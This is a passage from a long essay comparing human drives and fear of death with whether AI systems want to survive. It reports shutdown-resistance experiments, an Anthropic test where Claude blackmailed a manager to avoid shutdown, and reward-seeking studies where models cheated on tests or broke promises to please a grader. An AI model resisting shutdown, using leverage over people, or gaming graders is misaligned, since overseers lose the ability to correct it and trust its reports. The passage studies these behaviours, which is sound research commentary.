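Those babies could already crawl, so they might have learned to be wary. Joseph Campos and his colleagues later lowered younger babies onto the deep side, and the babies' hearts slowed, which usually indicates interest. The hearts of babies who had been crawling for some weeks sped up instead. People's fear of heights therefore seems to depend partly on experience of moving around.

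None of these reactions is about death itself, and each fails to occur in some dangerous situations. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and much less on a lack of oxygen. That buildup was a good enough sign of suffocation for animals that never flew, but a pilot whose cabin slowly loses pressure can feel fine, or even cheerful, until she loses consciousness.

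Knowing about danger doesn't fully replace innate reactions to it. People born unable to feel pain presumably want to live as much as anyone, but as children they often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones.

### Defensive circuits and felt fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent decades studying how rats learn to freeze at a tone that comes before a shock. Much of this learning depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. LeDoux came to think it was a mistake to call the amygdala the brain's fear centre, as many people do. In his view, it belongs to a *defensive circuit*, which detects threats and produces freezing, a racing heart and stress hormones. He thinks the feeling of fear arises separately, when the cortex uses memory, concepts and a sense of self to interpret what is happening as danger to oneself.

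Amygdala activity and the feeling of fear can each occur without the other. Threatening pictures that appear too briefly for people to notice can activate the amygdala without making them feel afraid. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues reported that three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain panicked when they inhaled air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide. One of them was well known to researchers because snakes, spiders and horror films didn't frighten her. So people can feel fear without an intact amygdala, though a different defensive circuit may have produced that panic.

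Panksepp, by contrast, thought that the deep circuits produced the feeling themselves. But on either view, defensive circuits alone can't easily explain the courier's dread at night. With no lorry, drop or predator in her bedroom to trigger it, the dread has to start with a thought, which she can have only if she knows what death is.

### When children grasp death

In a 1984 review, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent divided the concept of death into three parts: death is irreversible, it ends all of the body's functions, and it happens to all living things. Most children came to understand all three between the ages of five and seven. Many younger children thought a dead person might come back, or could still hear and feel.

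Children take longer to learn some parts of the concept of death. Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund (2004) showed children a puppet play in which an alligator eats a mouse, then asked what the dead mouse could still do or feel. Older children mostly said it was no longer hungry, but they were more willing to say that it still loved its mother. They seem to have thought that hunger depends on the body more than love does.

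Virginia Slaughter and Maya Griffiths (2007) interviewed 90 children aged four to eight and found that those who understood death better were less afraid of it, even after allowing for age and general anxiety. A child who thinks that dead people lie awake underground may have more to fear than one who knows they feel nothing. The study can't show whether the understanding or the lower fear came first. Dread of no longer existing may develop later, and a three-year-old who is scared of dogs and loud noises probably doesn't yet fear death in the adult sense.

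### The exchange between Cannell and Byrnes

In an online discussion with Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, Steven Byrnes described two ways that a person might come to want to stay alive. Evolution might have given people drives that make them love being alive for its own sake, or people might work out that they need to be alive to get other things they want.

Cannell replied that this was a bad example, because people aren't born with a concept of death and the typical goal of avoiding it is mostly learned and instrumental. Byrnes conceded the point and suggested avoiding bodily injury as a better example. Pain is an innate drive that makes people avoid injury, but they can also avoid injury for instrumental reasons. For example, someone might turn down a risky outing because she has a big game on Sunday.

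Cannell and Byrnes still disagreed about where the wish to live comes from. Cannell thinks people are born with a drive for *empowerment*, roughly the ability to influence what happens next, and that once they understand death, they recognise it as the loss of all such influence. Byrnes thinks people can come to want influence by reasoning about how to satisfy curiosity or almost any other drive. If Cannell is right, the wish to live comes from an innate drive, even though each person has to learn that death would end their influence.

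Byrnes conceded that the goal of survival is both learned and instrumental. The evidence from children supports the claim that it is learned. It is less clear that the goal is instrumental, because many people would still want to live even if someone else could finish all their work.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from *categorical* desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. The courier wants lunch tomorrow if she is alive then, but the prospect of being hungry gives her no reason to make sure that she is. Her desire to see her child grow up does give her a reason. Her survival can therefore be instrumental to a goal that nobody else could fulfil for her.

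This explains the helmet well but the dread less well. A purely instrumental goal should stop affecting people once they can do nothing more about it, yet people dread a death they know they can't escape. Byrnes's account of motivation suggests a reason. If thoughts can set off innate reactions, as the thought of cake does, the thought of dying might set off reactions that evolved for falls and predators. The dread, like the fear of lorries, would then combine something learned with an innate reaction.

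### Whether a machine would want to survive

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who expect robots to seize power confuse intelligence with motivation. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from a 2018 book, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and this ability doesn't supply the goal itself. In his view, intelligent humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but an intelligence that people design need not want these things.

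In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that animals have survival instincts because animals without them left fewer descendants. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such an instinct.

Stephen Omohundro argues, without mentioning instincts, that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay switched on. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that he calls subgoals like staying switched on "drives" because a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

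The computer scientist Stuart Russell's preferred example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. In a 2019 exchange with Zador and LeCun, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he stresses that the robot has no built-in emotions or survival instinct and that its only goal is to fetch the coffee. *Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that certain subgoals, such as survival, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.

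Pinker, Zador and LeCun explain why a machine need not have an innate drive to survive, while Omohundro and Russell explain why it could have a reason to survive anyway. Both explanations can be right, but using the word "instinct" for both the drive and the instrumental goal obscures this. Russell has called it mathematically false that machines have no reason to have a "self-preservation instinct", although the robot in his own example has no instinct. LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee. That is true of an instrumental goal, but a real instinct would remain, just as the courier still jumps out of the way of a lorry after delivering her last parcel.

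The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton similarly conflates the two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he took a story about a chatbot planning to copy itself to mean that AI systems want to survive "like we do". When the magazine asked whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve its goals. That would give the agent a practical reason to survive, like the courier's reason for wearing a helmet, without the flinch or dread that comes with fear.

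The main dispute is about how strong the instrumental motive would be and whether designers can control it. LeCun says that subgoals influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do, and cites as evidence that solitary animals such as orangutans don't seek to dominate. This is weak evidence, since an orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others. Subgoals can also be strong motives, as when the courier works all evening to pay her rent.

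LeCun also says that building a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective would be as stupid as building a car without brakes. Russell answers that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. His example is Facebook, which LeCun says used to maximise clicks but later stopped.

### When survival is useful

A small calculation shows the conditions under which Russell's argument holds. Suppose that getting the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else matters to it. A person will switch it off with probability *p*, and if that happens, something else will bring the coffee with probability *q*. The robot can prevent the switch-off by giving up *c* units of value.

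If the robot accepts the risk, its expected score is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). If it prevents the switch-off, its score is 1 − *c*. It therefore does better by resisting only if

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)

In Russell's version, resisting carries no penalty and nobody else will bring the coffee, so the robot resists however small *p* is. If resisting did carry a penalty, a robot with a 50 percent chance of being switched off would accept any penalty below 0.5. If a second robot would bring the coffee nine times out of ten, that limit falls to 0.05. Once the coffee has arrived, being switched off no longer affects the robot's goal, so it would accept no penalty to prevent it.

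Zador objects that attacking people invites retaliation, which raises *c* in the formula. A penalty for resisting would raise it too. Russell replied that he had defined his problem without such costs. His example proves that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist, but it doesn't show how often resistance will be worthwhile for real agents.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one possible future. A living agent could usually get the same future by doing nothing, and it also has other options. When it can, survival is at least as good as death for any goal, and better for many.

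For example, suppose there are three outcomes. Shutdown leads to one of them, while a surviving agent can choose any of the three. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, there is a two-thirds chance that it prefers an outcome it can get only by surviving. Otherwise it gets the outcome it prefers either way, and we can suppose it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses survival five times out of six. With ten outcomes, it does so 95 percent of the time.

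The result is even stronger if shutdown leaves the outcome to chance and a surviving agent could shift the odds in any direction. An agent with nearly any possible goal would then prefer to survive, and would accept at least a small risk to do so.

Tarsney points out that in real choices, surviving usually means giving something up, so we often can't say which option is better without knowing the agent's goals. The argument is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because they would have to give up less.

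An AI system's goals are not random either. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for what people want. Even if survival helps with one of them, it may conflict with the rest. Thorstad adds that the argument needs further assumptions to show that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also frustrate many goals.

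An agent might even want to be shut down. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it expects a better outcome from continuing to run, and will press the switch itself if it expects a better outcome from stopping. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the switch and cares only about what follows.

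Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing he has found in the street than leave it, but he drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. In Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues that an AI system should pursue its goals only while it is running and subject to further instructions. In Williams's terms, such a system would have conditional desires and no categorical ones.

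Boudry rejects the idea that complex, long-term goals inevitably bring a drive for self-preservation. He observes that a chess program doesn't resist when someone switches it off just before checkmate. But an ordinary chess program has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it, so Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to it. Boudry concedes that AI systems that had to compete and reproduce without human supervision could evolve a robust drive to survive.

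A system can also want to continue without resisting shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that resisting would require both a way to interfere with the shutdown and a policy of doing so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that the best strategies for most goals tend to avoid shutdown, because a switched-off agent has no further options. To conclude that such agents would disempower humanity, we would also have to assume that they see this as necessary to avoid being switched off.

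Omohundro's argument also implies a difference between survival as an instrumental goal and the fear of death. The chess robot's goal is for something to keep playing chess, so losing one of many copies would matter less to it, whereas few people would be so reassured by the existence of a copy. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's. A robot facing destruction might even agree to have its goals partly changed so that some of those goals survive.

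### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research began reporting that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were working through a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some of them prevented the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

Thorstad reports that the later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 percent for its o3, but only to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent as well.

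*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs.

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown in advance | 7% |
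| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. The team concludes that the models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous, and that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing its task or saving its progress.

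The last row fits LeCun's prediction about the coffee robot well, since the models stopped resisting once they had finished the job. But the first row fits Russell's prediction. Gemini often tried to avoid the shutdown because it would interfere with the maths, even though nobody had told Gemini to protect itself.

One reader objected to the team's conclusion, arguing that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will avoid shutdown to finish a task, and that clear instructions may simply outweigh that motive. One of the researchers replied that a motive that lasts only as long as a task is very different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, because users can control it by stating their priorities. The reader thought this difference was less important, since a model that concludes in every new task that it should avoid shutdown could be about as dangerous as one with a lasting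 goal of surviving.

The researcher's position depends on instructions being reliable. They worked very well in the Google DeepMind test, but the team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. Thorstad also urges caution about the evidence of resistance, because the Palisade study used one task, the models did no real harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from Grok 4.

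Blackmail is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude learned from fictional company emails that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Boudry explains this as imitation, because Claude had learned from human writing how people behave in stories of office intrigue, and the emails pointed heavily towards blackmail.

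Anthropic's results only partly support him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. So Claude wasn't usually playing along with what it had said was a test. But it could still have been imitating people, because a person who believed the threat was real would also be more likely to act on it.

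A model could also value survival for its own sake. Training might produce this if staying on repeatedly led to reward, just as money may become a goal for a miser. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a designer wants an agent to shut down, and the agent learns to value steps towards shutting down. If the agent treats that learned value as a reward in itself, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

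### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the tests at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the model has no clear instruction to put shutdown first.

| Change to the test | The model wants to finish its task | The model imitates human text | The model values survival itself |
|---|---|---|---|
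| Another model will finish the task equally well | Stops resisting | Depends on how the scene reads | Still resists |
| Plain wording replaces talk of deletion and death | Little change | Resists less | Little change, if it still understands the threat |
| The task can succeed only if the model shuts down | Shuts itself down | Depends on how the scene reads | Resists, and the task fails |

The evidence about wording is mixed. Palisade reported that models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. Google DeepMind saw no such effect when it told models that a newer one would replace them, but those models also had clear instructions to comply. A model with a weak preference for survival and a strong one for obedience will look fully willing to shut down. Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

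Researchers could look for a weak preference by letting a model choose freely between continuing to run and doing slightly better at its task. They would also have to make the situation believable. In the version with an advance instruction, Gemini's output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89 percent of the runs in which it didn't comply.

Models may also resist shutdown because they imitate their training data, which includes a lot of writing by people who don't want to die and stories about machines that don't want to either. Testing for this takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers train two otherwise similar models, one without the stories about machines, and give both the same shutdown message. Imitation would be the most likely explanation if only the model trained on the stories resisted. If both resisted until their task was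 done, they would most likely be resisting in order to finish it.

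## What today's AI systems have in place of drives and emotions

A language model such as Claude does not need to eat or pay rent. But it may seem to have motives much like the courier's, because its developers train it with rewards, it can work towards a goal for hours, and it sometimes writes as if it were frustrated or afraid.

### Why training reward is not an appetite

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This stage is called *pretraining*. Later, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and a *grader*, often another program, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is therefore a reward in the same sense as the courier's first bite at a new sandwich shop.

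Hunger does more than a training score does. It makes the courier look for lunch now and enjoy it more when she gets it. A training score comes after the attempt is over and doesn't depend on any need, so a model's millionth correct answer can score as high as its first. Once people are using the model, there is usually no score. The courier will stop going to a shop after a few bad sandwiches. A model can adjust to what it reads during a conversation, but it usually starts the next one with the same weights.

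Reward also needn't become what the trained agent wants. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and his colleagues described an agent trained with a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right anyway. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that if these theorems applied to people, learning would force everyone into drug addiction. But someone who never tries a drug never gets the reward that would make her crave it.

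Training may produce something closer to a habit than to a motive. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research imagines a system that is rewarded for picking up rubbish. Training strengthens whatever circuit makes the system grab nearby rubbish, and that circuit need not predict anything. Redwood Research reserves the word "motivation" for a pattern in the system that favours actions based on a prediction that they will lead to a particular result. Motivation in this sense requires prediction, but not feeling or a coherent long-term goal.

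Some of the annoying things chatbots do look like habits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who compares them to the knee-jerk reflex. For example, Claude may keep writing in the style of a clickbait headline after a user has repeatedly told it to stop. The style serves no purpose in the conversation, so it is probably left over from training, when somebody gave it a high score.

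### Agents with needs built in

Some researchers have given artificial agents something closer to hunger. In 2001, Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam described a simulated robot that had to collect energy from lights. It had a hunger signal that rose as its energy ran low, a pain signal for bumping into things, and a restlessness signal for staying in one place. From these it calculated the strength of four emotions: happiness, sadness, fear and anger. The strongest emotion served as its reward. In 2018, Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker surveyed work on emotion in reinforcement learning agents and found that designers had derived emotions from several sources, including bodily needs and evaluations of events, and had used them to speed up learning or to show people what a robot was doing.

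These robots had needs in a sense that a language model doesn't, because a variable inside them ran down and changed what they did. Agents in homeostatic reinforcement learning, which are rewarded for reducing a drive, have needs in the same sense.

*Functional Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a design that also includes learned goals. The agent starts with innate reactions to raw sensations, such as positive valence for a sweet taste. Whatever else it has in mind during such a reaction acquires some of that valence. Wang compares the innate reactions to a tap and the learned valence to a cup that the tap fills. Eating enough turns off the innate reaction to food until the agent is hungry again, which prevents overeating. Learned valence doesn't refill by itself, so it runs out if the thing that acquired it is no longer followed by the innate reaction.

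Each learned value stays tied to the drive that produced it. When the agent is full, everything it has learned to like because of food loses its appeal, but the agent doesn't forget what it learned. This would help the agent in the earlier example that kept working for coins when it no longer needed a meal. Money would seldom lose its appeal, because it would be tied to many drives.

Wang's design is theoretical, and on this point it doesn't match what rats do. When they were full, Balleine's rats kept working for pellets unless they had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before. Under Wang's design, they would have slowed down at once. An engineer might still want the connection, because an artificial agent doesn't need to copy a rat's mistakes.

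Wang explains several emotions by what they do for the agent. Fear anticipates harm, while pain is the reaction when harm comes. Anger protects something the agent has learned to value. Normally, an agent that meets something bad where it expected something good gradually loses its liking for the good thing. This helps an animal when it should simply leave, but not when it could drive off a rival. Anger temporarily stops this loss, which gives the agent time to deal with the rival.

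It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an artificial agent has a need. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated world where they had to explore and remember where food was. The agents learned to search in a structured way and plan ahead, much as foraging insects and rodents do. An agent might behave this way because its need for food rises and falls, or because it has learned a routine that scores well. Researchers could test which explanation is right by secretly topping up an agent's energy. An agent with an appetite should then stop looking for food, while one with only a routine should carry on.

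### Models that follow the grader

After extensive training, a language model might learn to aim for high scores regardless of what the people who set the task wanted. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that aims to do what its developers intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and academic papers. One set described graders that prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on this set and another on a set with the preferences reversed,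 then gave both the same programming tasks. If each copy used the quotation marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

The documents had to describe a grader and users who disagreed, because a model that knew only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake. Putting this information in the model's instructions wouldn't have worked well, since capable models often recognise a test and choose what they think the tester wants.

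To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

The team then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results changed much less for conflicts between two of the other parties. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others.

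Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, since quotation marks don't matter much. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| What the model believed the grader rewards | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
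|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed how often it kept its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. When it believed honesty would be rewarded, the late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

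The model's written reasoning sometimes made the motive explicit. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests also became more responsive to the grader. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

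In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, but one failed replication can't establish the cause.

Models newer than o3 also show signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during training, its behaviour changed and its scores fell.

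The motive may be active only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten reports that Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated often but, like the ordinary model, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was in plain view. A visible grader works like the smell of a bakery, except that a person would eventually get hungry without the smell.

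### How training could spread a taste for reward

Biologists use the *Price equation* to calculate how natural selection makes a trait more or less common. It divides the change into one part that depends on how closely the trait is associated with success and another that depends on how the trait itself changes as it passes from one generation to the next. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI training.

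Suppose a model begins half of its attempts at a set of problems with a cheerful remark. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others succeed 40 percent of the time. If training made the model imitate its successful attempts, it would begin 60 percent of its next attempts with such a remark. This increase could happen even if the remark never helped and the model made it only when a problem looked easy.

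*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on patterns of activity inside a model learning to solve school maths problems. To isolate the first part of the equation, the researchers kept each answer's score for a pattern fixed during training. A pattern's initial correlation with correct answers predicted well whether the pattern became more or less common, but not how much it changed.

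In December 2026, researchers from four organisations published a broader framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) reports that they tested it on several kinds of training and different model sizes. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one of these, since working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in any environment, whereas a trick for solving equations earns them only in maths.

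As a rough comparison, a child whose parents praise her only for tidying her room may simply learn to tidy. If they praise her for hundreds of unrelated things, it becomes more useful to learn what pleases them.

*Physics of RL* makes the same argument with a simple mathematical model. Even if thoughts about reward are very rare at the start, they can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. Each time these thoughts are ten times rarer at the start, multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly fixed amount makes up for it. The model is a hypothesis about real training, but the rise across the o3 snapshots is consistent with it.

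### Reward-seeking is more like wanting money

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, argues that today's methods produce models that "want high scores". He also thinks that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, according to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). If models want high scores, that wish could resemble hunger or the courier's wish for wages.

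This wish can be called learned or innate, depending on whether we compare training to a childhood or to evolution. The model acquires it through experience in training, and no designer put it there on purpose, which suggests it is a learned goal. But every copy of the finished model has it from the first moment of use, as a baby has hunger.

The courier's hunger depends little on her beliefs about what hunger is good for. The o3 snapshots, however, changed their behaviour when they acquired new beliefs about what earned approval, much as the courier would take different jobs if she learned that they paid better. Approval is also like money in that it has been useful in a wide variety of situations.

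The experiments don't show whether approval is a final goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it for something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. Developers might distinguish the two by convincing a model that a score will affect nothing and that nobody will see it. A model that wanted approval only as a means should then stop pursuing it.

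If the model kept seeking approval, we couldn't be sure it valued approval for its own sake, because approval might only have a stored value left over from training. An animal's stored value for something fades when that thing stops leading to reward, but a stored value could last indefinitely in a model whose weights no longer change.

Reward-seeking may be more like hunger in that it can be satisfied. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task. Once it has a perfect score, it may want nothing more until the next task. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving models the scores they want, provided developers don't catch them doing anything dangerous. A satisfied model has less to gain from taking power from its developers.

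This would work less well for related motives that training might favour just as much. For example, a model might want training to preserve its habits, and a perfect score on today's task wouldn't guarantee that.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving models a harmless form of reward-seeking. If training is going to encourage some unwanted motive anyway, developers could try to choose which one. Such a motive would be closer to an innate drive, since the designers would have put it there.

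### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal representations of emotions such as fear and desperation. They began with a list of 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion.

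They then fed the stories back into the model. As a model processes text, its state at each point is a long list of numbers. For each emotion, the team averaged these numbers over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result was an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity characteristic of one emotion, such as fear.

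The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. The team gave the model messages that differed only in how much of a painkiller the user said they had taken. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

The next experiment tested whether the vectors influence what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and summarised the choices as Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

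A correlation could simply mean that the model recognises which activities are nice. The team therefore *steered* the model by adding a vector to its internal state while it read about an activity. Adding "blissful" raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with its rival would then win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile".

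Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that steering also changed an early version of Sonnet 4.5's use of blackmail. The tests were similar to the one in which Claude threatened to reveal a manager's affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed people in 22 percent of runs across a set of scenarios. Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. When the team subtracted "calm", one response presented the choice as blackmail or death.

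More emotion didn't always lead to more blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Turning down "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

In another experiment, the model was given programming tasks that it couldn't complete without cheating. "Desperate" became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. This resembles what SlimeMoldTimeMold expect of an emotion, since the behaviour reduced the signal that had prompted it. Adding "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

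### Fear without a body, and hunger without a need

These representations don't last in the way human emotions do. They reflect whichever emotion matters most for the text the model is reading or about to write. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" representation was first active when the model read the manager's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and later when the model planned its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found no continuous activity that tracked Claude's own mood. However, the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation and might recover an emotion from there.

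Barrett's theory that people make emotions by applying concepts to bodily signals partly fits these findings. Claude has learned the concepts from human writing, and they affect what it does, but it has no heartbeat or aching stomach to apply them to. Denton and Craig would have less reason to see an emotion here, because the homeostatic emotions they describe require a bodily sensation.

Sofroniew and colleagues presume that language models represent hunger and tiredness as well as emotions, since people write about these states too. They chose to study emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or frustration but rarely claim to be hungry outside role-play. In people, hunger is more basic than emotion, and babies feel it long before they can feel proud or guilty. In a language model, the concepts of hunger and emotion both come from human writing, and the emotion concepts seem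 to influence its behavior more.

The nearest thing to a shortage in these tests was the model's limit on how much text it could process. Late in a long programming session, "desperate" became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its allowance. A falling reserve had changed the model's internal state, as low energy does in an animal. But the model had to notice the shortage and interpret it as a reason for desperation, which is closer to worrying about money than to being hungry. Ghrelin can make the courier hungry even when she hasn't thought about food.

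None of this shows whether Claude feels anything. A model that predicts human writing needs to represent desperation, because desperate characters behave differently from calm ones. A novelist also has to keep track of a character's fear, but can do so without being afraid. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about the character's emotions affect the performance.

In the steering experiments, changing the vectors changed the model's choices, so the emotional language is not only decoration. But the experiments show effects on behaviour, and a feeling is something in addition to those effects. Someone who thinks that any state with the right causes and effects is felt could count the results as some evidence of feeling, depending on how closely the causes and effects match. The match is not close, because a fear can belong to Claude in one sentence and to a fictional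 character in the next. Someone who thinks that feelings need a living body would not count the results as evidence at all.

### Whether alignment should start from affect

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) argue that this effort should start from how affect (pleasant and unpleasant states) arises in living things.

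Sennesh and Ramstead begin with the difficulty of learning a person's values from her behaviour. What she does depends on both her values and her beliefs, so many combinations of the two can explain the same action. If the courier rides past a sandwich shop, she may dislike the sandwiches or believe the shop is closed. Asking her doesn't fully solve this, because people often report their preferences inaccurately. They conclude that an AI system has to model how people's affective states form, including the bodily facts behind them.

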